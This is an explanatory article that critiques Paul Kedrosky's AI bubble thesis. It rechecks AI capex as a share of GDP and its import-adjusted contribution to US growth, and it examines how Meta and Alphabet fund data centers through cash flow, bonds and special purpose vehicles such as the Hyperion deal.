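# Critiques of Paul Kedrosky's AI bubble thesis and the bullish counterarguments

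## Kedrosky's 2025 warning and the first checks on its numbers

Technology companies are building data centers for artificial intelligence at a pace with few precedents, and economists and investors disagree about whether the centers will earn back their cost. Paul Kedrosky, an investor at the venture firm SK Ventures and a research fellow at MIT, is among the best-known doubters. Since July 2025 he has argued that the buildout is one of the largest investment bubbles in history, though he considers AI itself an important technology.

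Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Most AI capex comes from the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta. To compare their spending with booms in the much smaller economies of the past, analysts express it as a share of GDP, dividing a year's spending by the value of everything the country produced that year. This share is easy to confuse with a contribution to growth, which is the number of percentage points of GDP growth that come from the change in one kind of spending. If spending rises from 0.5% to 1% of GDP in a year, it is still a small share of the economy, but it adds about half a point to growth, a quarter of the total if the economy grows by 2%.

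### The 2% estimate

The warning appeared in a July 2025 post, "Honey, AI Capex Is Eating the Economy". Its most widely repeated figure was that AI capex had reached about 2% of US GDP. Fortune (2025) presented this as Kedrosky's own estimate, but in the passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on July 19, Kedrosky wrote that "one analyst recently speculated" that the share might be about 2%, "given a standard multiplier", and credited the author Ed Conard with passing the figure on. Kedrosky did not name the analyst. It may have been Jens Nordvig. Edwards (2025), in *AI spending added 0.5% to GDP growth*, mentions Nordvig as a Substack writer with his own AI capex estimate, and an August 2025 blog post, *Paul Kedrosky*, credits a chart of infrastructure booms to Kedrosky and Nordvig together.

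The arithmetic behind the 2% comes from Rohail Saleem, in *AI CapEx Might Equal ~2 Percent Of US GDP In 2025*, who retold the post for the technology site Wccftech. It starts with Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, whose data center sales were running at $156 billion a year. Suppose that Nvidia collects half of all the money that goes into AI data centers. Total AI capex is then $312 billion. Double that, to allow for the further spending it sets off, and the total is $624 billion. Divide by a US GDP of about $30 trillion:

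$156 billion ÷ 0.5 × 2 ÷ $30,000 billion = 2.08%

These dollar amounts are Saleem's and do not appear in the passage that Willison quoted, though they match its description.

The doubling is the most serious problem. A multiplier is an estimate of how much total output rises when someone spends an extra dollar, as a builder's wages become a grocer's revenue, the grocer hires, and so on. Estimating that is reasonable, but it makes the $624 billion a guess at the boom's effect on the economy rather than an amount of capex. The figure therefore can't be compared with railroad or telecom spending that nobody has doubled. Without the multiplier, AI capex is 1.04% of GDP. A multiplier of two is also high when so much of the equipment is imported. Furman (2026), working independently of Kedrosky, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the buildout's effect on US GDP is only about 0.3% because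 of those imports.

The calculation also divides Nvidia's worldwide chip sales by the GDP of the US alone. The research group Epoch AI assumes a US share of about 70% when it estimates spending on data center networking gear, roughly in line with where the hyperscalers spend. Applying that share to the $312 billion leaves about $218 billion, or 0.7% of GDP.

The estimate could also err in the opposite direction. Saleem gives no source for the assumption that Nvidia receives half of AI capex, and the total depends heavily on it. If Nvidia's share were a third, total capex would be $468 billion, and if it were two-thirds, $234 billion. In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, a December 2025 interview with the economist Paul Krugman, Kedrosky said that equipment makes up 65% to 70% of a data center's cost. If so, Nvidia's assumed half of capex would be nearly three-quarters of all equipment spending.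 That is a lot for one supplier, even a dominant one, so the true total may well have been above $312 billion.

Another method is to add up the spending that the buyers, the hyperscalers, report. Kedrosky told Krugman that he had tried this too, because official statistics have no line for AI. The usual category, information processing equipment plus software, includes much that is unrelated to AI and leaves out data center buildings. Company reports, however, cover spending in every country and include assets such as Amazon's delivery warehouses. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, used this measure in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) and put hyperscaler capex at 1.4% of US GDP in 2025. He was not writing about Kedrosky.

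A fair figure for 2025 is therefore around 1%, about half the headline figure. In the first quarter of 2026, however, the four hyperscalers and the software company Oracle together reported about $150 billion of capex, which Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, equates to about 2% of US GDP without a multiplier. Some of that money still went abroad, but the headline figure from July 2025, too high at the time, was close to right nine months later.

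Kedrosky has been looser with numbers in conversation. He told Krugman that annualized AI capex was probably over $1 trillion. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, put the five biggest spenders' combined total for 2025 at a little over $400 billion. Smaller companies and other countries might fill part of the gap, but Kedrosky did not explain how. When asked in the same interview how the boom compared with telecoms, he cited a figure of about 14% for nonresidential fixed investment. That category covers all business investment in buildings, equipment and software, and AI is a modest part of it.

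### Railroads and telecom

A worse error involved the railroad comparison. Kedrosky wrote that AI data center spending was "likely around 20% of the peak spending on railroads, as a percentage of GDP". On his chart, railroad spending peaks near 6% of GDP, and a fifth of that is 1.2%, so the comparison seems to have used a figure without the multiplier. Saleem, however, reported that peak railroad spending had been about 20% of GDP, and concluded that the AI boom could grow much more before it reached that level.

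In *AI is propping up the US economy* (2025), a discussion thread on the forum Hacker News, one reader looked for a source for the 20% figure and could not find one. The reader did find an economic history paper in which railroad investment contributed 4.31% of US GDP between 1848 and 1854, and 2.5% to 2.9% in each decade from the 1830s to the 1850s. A study of Britain's railway mania did contain a figure near 20% of GDP, but investors spent that total mostly over four years, or about 5% a year.

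The height of the railroad peak is disputed. Columbia Business School, reporting an earlier estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh that AI investment could average 2.8% of GDP, calls this larger than the railroad boom at its peak, which cannot be true if the peak was 6%, as Kedrosky has it. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of years, since Kedrosky had the 1880s in mind and a single peak year is higher than an average over several. Nineteenth-century GDP is also an unreliable denominator. It leaves out the food and clothing that families produced for themselves, as another commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out, and so makes any industry's share look bigger. The choice of peak matters a good deal because 1.2% is a fifth of Kedrosky's peak but more than two-fifths of any peak below 2.8%.

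The telecom numbers are firmer, and Kedrosky's claim about them was slightly premature. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he found that AI data center spending had already passed the dot-com telecom peak and trailed only the railroads. In *Will data centers crash the economy?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2025) noticed that the chart seemed to show telecom capex for 2020, when companies were building 5G and fiber networks. He cited a 2004 paper that put the figure for 2000 at $120 billion, around 1.2% of GDP. By that measure, AI spending in mid-2025 had matched the telecom peak but not yet passed it. Smith thought Kedrosky's point still stood because AI spending was continuing to climb.

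Slok also puts the telecom peak at 1.2% of GDP, in 2000. Hyperscaler spending in 2025 exceeded that, at 1.4%, if spending abroad is included. If only 70% of it was spent in the US, the domestic total fell just short. Spending in 2026 is above the telecom peak on either basis. Slok also compares the buildout with housing, which Kedrosky's chart did not include. US housing investment reached 6.6% of GDP in 2005, more than twice what forecasters expect from the hyperscalers at the end of the decade. The telecom collapse brought on the mildest recession since the Second World War, and the housing collapse did far more damage, so it matters which of the two booms the AI buildout ends up closer to in size.

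### What Kedrosky means by a bubble

Kedrosky's case rests on a claim about what usually happens when an economy builds a new layer of infrastructure. He gives the fullest short version in a March 2026 interview with the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’*. He says there that AI is a bubble because it is probably one of the five largest capex bubbles in history. That is circular, and large spending is not a bubble if it pays off. But he goes on to argue that builders put up more than anyone can use, the assets earn too little to service the debt behind them, a series of crashes follows, and eventually somebody finds another use for what remains. His precedents are canals, railroads, rural electrification and fiber optics.

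A bubble in this sense means building so much infrastructure that it cannot repay its financing, whether or not the technology is useful. Kedrosky told Thompson that an infrastructure bubble does not imply that language models don't work. Railroads were a very good idea, and by 1900 they made up about 62% of the value of the US stock market. But by his account, roughly half of the track miles laid at the peak of mid-century building were later abandoned, and there were repeated financial crashes along the way.

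Why would capable people overbuild like this? Kedrosky's answer is that each of them is behaving sensibly. A property developer who leases a building to Google or Meta has one of the safest tenants in the world. A lender to that developer looks at the same tenant and stops worrying about what goes on inside the building. A technology company expects only two or three firms to survive, wants to be one of them, and can put up with losses until then. Officials hear that the country is in a race with China. Suppose four companies each build enough for 40% of the future market. None of the four plans is mad, and together they come to 160% of the market. Kedrosky calls this a "rational bubble", and considers the present one unusual because it joins real estate, easy credit, new technology and government encouragement, where earlier American bubbles had only some of these. (In finance theory the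 term usually means something narrower, an asset price that investors knowingly pay above its worth because they expect it to keep rising. Kedrosky's version is closer to a failure of coordination.)

Finally, Kedrosky argues that AI is worse than its precedents because its chips don't last, whereas fiber stayed in the ground after the telecom crash until someone had a use for it. He warned in the July 2025 post that "These are not railroads", and later compared a data center full of chips to a warehouse full of bananas. The industry usually replies that the building, cooling and power connection will last, and that the owner can put in new chips. Kedrosky agrees, but points out that chips are most of the cost, so replacing them means paying for most of the data center again. How quickly the chips wear out is a separate dispute.

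One of the weaker parts of the argument is its list of famous booms that ended badly, which is selective and so is weak evidence of how often large buildouts go wrong. The argument is also somewhat less neutral about the technology than Kedrosky's distinction implies. He told Krugman that language models were already in a "cul-de-sac", with improvement slowing sharply in almost every field except software, but models kept improving quickly through 2026, well beyond software. The bubble argument can survive that mistake, since people overbuilt railroads that worked. But better models attract more use, so more capacity can be built before it becomes too much. Thompson, who had been confident in 2025 that AI was a bubble, had lost that confidence by the March interview because AI companies' revenue was rising so fast.

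To answer the argument, a critic has to show that the data centers will earn enough to cover their costs, including replacement chips. Showing that AI is useful, or that the companies buying the chips are clever and rich, does not answer it.

### The scale of spending in 2026

AI spending has grown a great deal since Kedrosky's first post. Thompson reproduces a chart by Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan showing private AI spending of more than $700 billion in 2026. As a share of GDP, that exceeds the combined peak annual spending on the big public works of the 1930s, the Manhattan Project, the electricity boom of the 1940s, the Apollo program and the interstate highways. Thompson notes that the federal government paid for most of those earlier projects. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how a privately financed boom ends, though it is useful for judging scale.

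Company reports support the forecast. In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, West (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had data center capex of $130.65 billion in the first quarter, 71% more than a year earlier, and planned about $700 billion for the full year. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh reported projections of more than $800 billion for those four companies and Oracle, or roughly 2.5% of US GDP. The five companies spent about $97 billion in 2020.

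In a draft for the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, Van Nieuwerburgh also forecasts further ahead than anyone else in this dispute, working from physical plans and without reference to Kedrosky's estimate. A data center campus that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs some $41 billion, around two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, which at that price is about $7.5 trillion, and to have begun paying for another 118 gigawatts due later. The total is $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, that is larger relative to the economy than the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecom booms.

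Most of that money is still unspent. If the five companies' capex is a rough proxy for all US spending in 2025 and 2026, those two years account for about $1.2 trillion of the $10.3 trillion. Spending would then have to average around $1.5 trillion in each of the remaining six years, nearly double the 2026 level. Slok reports a lower consensus forecast of about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, though it includes only the hyperscalers. Both forecasts assume that companies will carry out their plans, and companies can still cancel campuses they have not started.

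## How much AI spending adds to US growth once imports are subtracted

By October 2025, many economists were crediting AI with more than half of the 1.6% US growth in the first half of the year, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software made up about 4% of GDP in that period but 92% of GDP growth, as Fortune (2025) reported. Without those categories, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

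Kedrosky told Krugman much the same in December 2025, saying that AI capex had supplied more than half of first-half growth and had arguably kept the United States out of recession. He argued that people who credited tariffs with the economy's resilience therefore had the cause wrong. But if AI supplied a little over half of the 1.6% growth, the rest of the economy still added about 0.7 percentage points, which is weak growth but not a recession. Kedrosky also seemed to infer the growth figure from his estimate that AI capex was running at over $1 trillion a year, though growth depends on the change in spending, not its level.

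For the recession claim, he cited a new report from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. This was almost certainly the Economic Outlook that the OECD (2025) had published the day before. Stocktwits' *Global Economy Showing Resilience To Trump Tariffs* reports the OECD's finding that without AI spending, US GDP would have shrunk by 0.1% in the first half of 2025. Economists usually define a recession as a marked decline across much of the economy that lasts for months, and a 0.1% dip is closer to no change. If the 0.1% is an annual rate, the OECD credited AI with about 1.7 points of growth. That is more than Furman's calculation implies, so the OECD probably did not subtract imported equipment.

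### How 4% of the economy can supply most of its growth

What a category adds to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Furman's result requires the 4% to have expanded at an annual rate of about 37%:

4% × 37% ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The 1.5 points came to 92% of total growth because the other 96% of the economy was barely growing. In an economy growing at 4%, the same 1.5 points would have been less than 40% of growth. A high share can mean that AI spending is strong or that the rest of the economy is weak, and in early 2025 both were true. Estimates in percentage points are easier to compare because they don't depend on how fast the rest of the economy is growing.

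The 92% also looks somewhat high. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, reports that this kind of investment grew at annual rates of 36% in the first quarter and 20% in the second. That would add about 1.1 percentage points to growth on average, or 70% of the total, which is also what the research firm Evercore ISI estimated before subtracting imports. Revisions to the official data may explain the difference.

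Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank, made a different objection. Companies were buying computers and software long before ChatGPT, so only the increase over the usual amount can be due to AI. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, his briefing notes for EPI, covers data center and power construction, information processing equipment, software, and research and development, which together make up 7.7% of GDP. They contributed 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, against 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to 2019. The excess is a little under 0.4 points before subtracting imports. His total is lower than Furman's even though it covers more kinds of spending, perhaps because he smoothed some of his figures over four quarters.

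*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, measured a similar set of categories over the first three quarters of 2025. Peerlabs (2026) gives the result as 0.97 percentage points of growth before subtracting imports, compared with 0.81 points for IT spending in 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom. Growth averaged 2.5% over that period in 2025, so the AI-related categories supplied about 39% of it. Bivens, using his smoothed figures, thought the AI wave still looked small compared with the late 1990s.

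### Subtracting imports

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians calculate it mainly from spending. They add up consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports, because the spending totals include foreign goods. Suppose a company builds a data center in Ohio for $100 million, including $60 million for servers from Mexico. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and US GDP rises by $40 million. The servers leave GDP unchanged because subtracting them as imports only cancels the $60 million already counted as investment, though commentators often describe imports as a "drag" on growth.

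Imports offset much of AI investment's contribution to US growth. Nvidia is an American company, but Asian factories make most of its chips, and foreign companies assemble many of the servers. Carpinelli and colleagues found that server imports in the first nine months of 2025 were almost double those of a year earlier, and that most came from Mexico and Vietnam. Subtracting technology imports lowers their estimate of technology investment's contribution to first-quarter growth from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Their estimates for the next two quarters, also after subtracting imports, are 0.6 and 0.2 points. They describe this as around 20% of growth, although their quarterly figures average about 15%. Consumer spending added more in each quarter (0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points), which undercuts a popular August 2025 estimate by Renaissance Macro Research that data centers had contributed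 more to growth that year than consumer spending.

The first-quarter figure is probably too low. Computer imports rose at an annual rate of 236%, while investment in computers rose by 104%, so companies were probably stockpiling machines they had not yet installed. GDP counts stockpiles as inventories, not equipment investment, so subtracting all the imports from equipment investment alone understates AI's contribution. Carpinelli and colleagues also measured what technology industries produced instead of what their customers spent, and got 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of first-half growth. That method captures cloud service sales as well as construction, but it also includes a lot of business unrelated to AI.

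Goldman Sachs gave the lowest estimate. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, complained of "a lot of misreporting" and said AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025*. For 2026, Goldman forecast a net effect of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, even though it expected AI to add about 1.5 points to capex growth (Fortune, 2026). In May, the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026) put the direct boost at around 0.2 points.

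Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* responds directly to Goldman. It estimates AI's contribution to 2025 growth at 0.4 points on the official figures, and 0.6 after correcting for IT equipment that the statistics miss. It argues that the zero estimate leaves out buildings, the non-IT equipment inside them, and spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. These objections are reasonable, and 0.4 points is close to what Carpinelli and colleagues found for the first three quarters.

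*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), gives the most transparent calculation. The economists add up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. Because some imported computers go to households, they subtract only part of that trade, based on the share of capital goods in total imports of capital and consumer goods. Axios reports the quarterly results in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth before imports and 0.14 after subtracting 0.61 for imports. In the first quarter of 2026, the contribution was 0.73 points, out of total growth of 2.1%.

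The 0.73 points in the Axios article already accounts for imports, since the appendix to the Fed note shows that the totals include net exports. Imports subtracted 0.45 points, so the figure before imports was about 1.18. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives 0.63 points out of 1.6% growth for the same quarter, also after imports. The two estimates probably differ because they use different versions of the GDP data, but in both, AI-related spending supplied more than a third of growth. The jump from 0.14 points to 0.73 in a single quarter partly reflects timing, since an imported server can arrive in December and go into a data center in February. The average of the two quarters, about 0.44 points, is therefore a better guide than either. It still includes all software and some power equipment unrelated to AI, though it leaves out networking gear.

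James Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, avoided some of the timing problem by comparing the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), he found that all information processing equipment, software and data center construction accounted for 50.2% of growth before subtracting imports. The share fell to 44% when he counted only computers and peripherals as equipment, and to 36% when he also subtracted net imports of computers and chips. He rounds that down to a third because some of the spending is not on AI.

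Subtracting imports lowers Knightley's 36% estimate less than it lowers the others. He adjusted import spending for inflation using a price index for electronic components. Because that index had risen steeply, he counted less of the increase in spending as additional equipment. If computer prices rose more slowly than component prices, his estimate is too high.

| Estimate | Period | Before imports | After imports |
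|---|---|---|---|
| Bivens, EPI | First half of 2025 | 0.76 points, of which under 0.4 above normal | Not estimated |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 points | Not estimated |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Over 1 point in the first quarter | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Goldman Sachs, in Gizmodo | 2025 | Not given | About zero |
| Morningstar | 2025 | Not given | 0.4 points |
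| Pantheon Macroeconomics | Spring 2026 | Not given | 0.2 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% to 50% of growth | 36% of growth |

All of these economists worked independently of Kedrosky. After subtracting imports, AI spending seems most likely to have added 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 as a whole, and the figure for 2026 is probably higher.

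### Nvidia's missing exports

The import adjustment may itself remove too much. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), published in August, follows a hypothetical chip through the national accounts. Nvidia designs the chip in the United States and pays foreign contractors $10,000 to manufacture it. It sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which builds it into a server and charges an American data center $50,000. Foreign companies have added $20,000 of value and Nvidia has added $30,000, so US GDP should rise by $30,000:

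$50,000 investment + $30,000 exports − $50,000 imports = $30,000

The official statistics contain no such export, and the sum becomes:

$50,000 investment + $0 exports − $50,000 imports = $0

US trade statistics miss the export because customs officials record goods that cross the US border, and Nvidia sells the chip when it is already abroad. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, told Epoch AI that customs documents do not cover sales like these. Nobody pays Nvidia separately for the design, so there is no export of intellectual property either. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's share out of its own GDP, so the value appears in no country's total. Apple's iPhones mostly avoid this problem because Apple imports them at the price it paid the factory and adds its markup afterwards.

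Epoch AI estimates that official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, using the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States as a proxy. It says the gap could approach two points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially. Carpinelli and colleagues raised the possibility that official figures understate growth in a footnote in January, but did not estimate by how much.

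The argument is convincing, and 0.3 points is large compared with most of the estimates in the table. But only part of it belongs to the American buildout, because some of Nvidia's profit comes from chips that end up in data centers in other countries. Those sales are also missing from US export figures, but they would exist without any data center construction in the US. The full correction would raise Goldman's estimate from zero to 0.3 points and the Fed economists' two-quarter average from 0.44 to about 0.74. The true figures are probably somewhat lower.

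### Stock prices and displaced investment

These sums exclude the extra money people spend because their shares have risen. Knightley calculates that household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, that comes to roughly $500 billion over three and a half years, or $144 billion a year (0.44% of GDP). This calculation attributes the whole rise to AI, which is generous. It also measures spending rather than a contribution to growth, so the result can't simply be added to Knightley's 36%.

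Bivens estimated that if the stock market's price-to-earnings ratio fell from 40 to 30, households would lose about $10 trillion and cut their spending by around $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He considers stock wealth a larger but more fragile support for the economy than capex. *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, EPI's later summary of his briefing, estimates that capex and stock wealth together add more than a percentage point to growth. Imports offset less of the wealth effect than of the capex effect because households spend most of their money on domestic services.

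Displaced investment, by contrast, lowers AI's net contribution to growth, because data centers compete with other projects for credit, electricity and construction workers. Furman qualified his own 92% figure by noting that without the AI boom, interest rates and power prices would probably have been lower, and other sectors might have made up about half of the lost growth. Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research warned that the building rush could make it harder to build houses (Ma, 2025, *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect*).

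Investment outside AI has been weak. Knightley finds that business investment outside computers and software fell year on year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, companies positive about AI have accounted for all the growth in capital investment at US public firms since early 2024. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, quotes Pantheon analysts who called the decline outside AI "worryingly broad-based".

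It is less clear that AI caused the weakness. Bivens blames uncertainty over tariffs, deportations and the independence of the Federal Reserve, along with upward pressure on interest rates. If data centers have been crowding out other projects, some of those projects would go ahead once the boom ended, but if tariffs are to blame, the economy would have little else to support growth.

### The recession claim

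In March 2026 Kedrosky told Thompson that AI capex was "like 50 to 80%" of GDP growth, "depending on the quarter and whose numbers you use". Several estimates that don't subtract imports fall in that range, including Evercore's 70%. Once imports are subtracted, most estimates run from about zero to a little over a third. The Bank of Italy paper and Goldman's estimate were public by March, but Kedrosky does not appear to have replied directly to the import argument, then or since.

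The claim that AI capex kept the United States out of recession in early 2025 is probably wrong. Growth was 1.6%, and Carpinelli and colleagues' figures for capex's contribution over the two quarters average 0.45 points, so the economy would still have grown by more than 1% without it. Epoch AI's correction doesn't change this remainder, because it adds the same amount to total growth as to Nvidia's part of it. The wealth effect is a better reason to worry. Bivens rejected the recession claim as of early 2026, but thought the combined boost from capex and stock wealth was nearly large enough that suddenly losing it could cause a recession. A fall in share prices could therefore do more immediate damage than a halt in construction.

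Kedrosky's bubble argument doesn't depend on how much AI spending adds to US growth after imports are subtracted. A company that pays $50,000 for a server has to earn back $50,000, whether the server was made in Taiwan or Texas. If companies stopped buying servers, American output would fall less because foreign factories would lose part of the business, but that wouldn't help whoever had financed the servers already in place.

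## Whether cash flow or borrowing pays for the data centers

In the autumn of 2025, people who dismissed worries about financing usually said that technology companies were paying for the data centers out of their very large profits. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, came close to this argument on October 29, when a reporter asked him what a sudden fall in technology investment would do to the economy. According to MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell’s Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025), he replied that the dot-coms had been "ideas rather than companies", while the companies investors now valued so highly "actually have earnings". He also said he didn't know how the investments would work out, and he did not mention Kedrosky or discuss debt. Roytburg (2025), not Powell, added in *Powell says that, unlike the dotcom boom, AI spending isn’t a bubble* that companies were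 mainly spending their own cash.

Roytburg quotes a Goldman Sachs note from the same period, in which the economist Joseph Briggs called the planned spending "sustainable". Briggs wrote that AI investment was then below 1% of US GDP, compared with 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms, and that AI's productivity gains could be worth $8 trillion to the economy in present value. The comparison with earlier booms is weaker now, because the five biggest spenders' capex is around 2.5% of GDP. The $8 trillion is an estimate for the whole economy, and much of it could go to the customers of AI companies instead of the companies that paid for the data centers.

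The bullish argument is more persuasive about who would bear the losses. Many telecom companies of 2000 had borrowed heavily and earned little, so they defaulted when the customers they expected didn't come. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have profitable older businesses and little debt for their size. If their data centers earn less than expected, their shareholders will lose money, but their lenders will still be repaid.

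Josh Bivens made a similar case in his EPI briefing notes in early 2026, without mentioning Kedrosky. He argued that the 2001 crash did little harm to the financial system because companies had mostly raised money by selling shares, and shareholders can lose money without defaulting on a debt. The housing crash did more harm because people had borrowed against homes whose prices then fell. Bivens compared American companies' investment with their cash flow to see which case AI resembled. The two were nearly equal, so companies as a whole could still pay for their investment out of current profits.

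That evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures cover all companies. Investment outside AI was shrinking, so other companies needed to borrow less, which could have masked heavy borrowing by a few technology companies. Bivens conceded that the financial sector is "great at hiding risks" from this kind of data.

### What is left after capex

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. A company with positive free cash flow can pay for its servers and have money left for dividends, share buybacks or debt repayment. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

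Meta's free cash flow was $10.6 billion in the last quarter before Powell spoke (Meta, 2025). By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen below $1 billion (Meta, 2026), and in the third quarter it was negative (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026).

| Meta | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $115.8 billion | $72.2 billion | $43.6 billion |
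| Third quarter of 2025 | $30.0 billion | $19.4 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta's operating cash flow rose about 9% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while its capital expenditures rose 80%. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) puts those expenditures at $34.9 billion. Meta expects capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion for all of 2026, which is more than its operating cash flow in 2025.

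Meta was already preparing for this in late 2025. It spent $26.3 billion on its own shares earlier in the year but bought none in the fourth quarter (Meta, 2026). Its cash and securities rose by $37 billion that quarter, but free cash flow was only $14 billion, so most of the increase must have come from outside the company, presumably from selling bonds.

Alphabet's deficit is larger. In the third quarter of 2026, it made a profit of $26.2 billion but had free cash flow of −$9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026). It sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. Its plan for the year requires it to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations bring in about $42 billion again, it will be $21 billion to $31 billion short.

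A company can make a large profit and still run out of cash because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years they expect it to last. A $50,000 server with a five-year life uses $50,000 of cash at once but reduces profit by only $10,000 a year. Earnings therefore look much healthier than cash flow during a fast buildout, and Powell's remark was about earnings. Earnings have begun to weaken too. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter operating income fell 37% from a year earlier, because costs rose 68% and revenue only 26%.

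By late 2026, Alphabet and Meta were no longer paying for everything out of current cash flow. They could still absorb large losses, which matters more for the financial system, but that doesn't show whether the spending will lose money. Paying in cash determines who takes a loss, but if Meta pays $35 billion in cash for servers that earn back $20 billion, it has wasted $15 billion, just as it would have with borrowed money.

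### Borrowing through separate companies

In December 2025 Kedrosky told Krugman that much of the borrowing had moved out of sight because technology companies now used special purpose vehicles (SPVs). These are separate legal entities that borrow to build a data center and lease it to a technology company. The lenders are often private credit firms, funds that lend in place of banks or public bond markets. They rely on the credit of a tenant such as Meta or Google rather than that of the SPV. In Kedrosky's "rational bubble" argument, this is one cause of overbuilding. He was describing the whole market and did not name Powell or Goldman.

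The best-known of these deals is Hyperion, a Meta campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital (Meta, 2025). The funds own 80% of the venture and contributed about $7 billion in cash, while Meta owns the other 20% and took out about $3 billion. The expected cost is $27 billion, which covers the buildings, power, cooling and network connections but apparently not the chips. This weakens one step in Kedrosky's argument, because the Hyperion lenders are paying for the parts of a data center that last longest and Meta has to pay for the chips separately.

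Most of the money came from bonds. Fortune (2025) reported that an SPV called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of them to the asset manager PIMCO and other investors, and that BlackRock, another asset manager, bought more than $3 billion. According to Business Standard, the SPV repays the debt gradually until it matures in 2049.

Meta agreed to rent the whole campus, but only for four years at first, with options to extend. Few lenders would finance a 24-year debt based on a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it pays the venture an amount that depends on what the campus is then worth, up to a cap. In a simplified example with invented numbers, if the guaranteed value is $20 billion and the campus is worth $14 billion when Meta leaves, Meta pays $6 billion. If the campus is worth $25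 billion, Meta pays nothing. The investment blogger findvalue23 writes in *Study* that Meta also covers construction costs beyond 105% of the budget.

The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. The Information reports that S&P's analysts considered the deal itself fairly risky and that Meta's backing reduced the risk. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on Hyperion, says the bond's rating in such deals tracks the tenant's credit. Both accounts support Kedrosky's claim that lenders judge such deals by the tenant's credit.

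Still, the bonds pay 6.58% interest, compared with 5.44% on Meta's own long-term bonds, a difference of about $310 million in the first full year. Their price rose about 10% when trading began, which probably erased most of the difference in yield. Investors seem to have quickly decided that buying the bonds was almost the same as lending to Meta. They became more demanding in 2026, when the trade publication Capacity reported visibly higher borrowing costs for Meta's financing vehicles, which by then included a second, Sopaipilla.

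Meta has kept the debt off its balance sheet, arguing that it doesn't control the activities that matter most to the venture's results. Its auditor, EY, accepted this but called the judgment "especially challenging" to audit, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). In its annual report, quoted in the same article, Meta put its maximum exposure at $45.95 billion, well above the value of the bonds.

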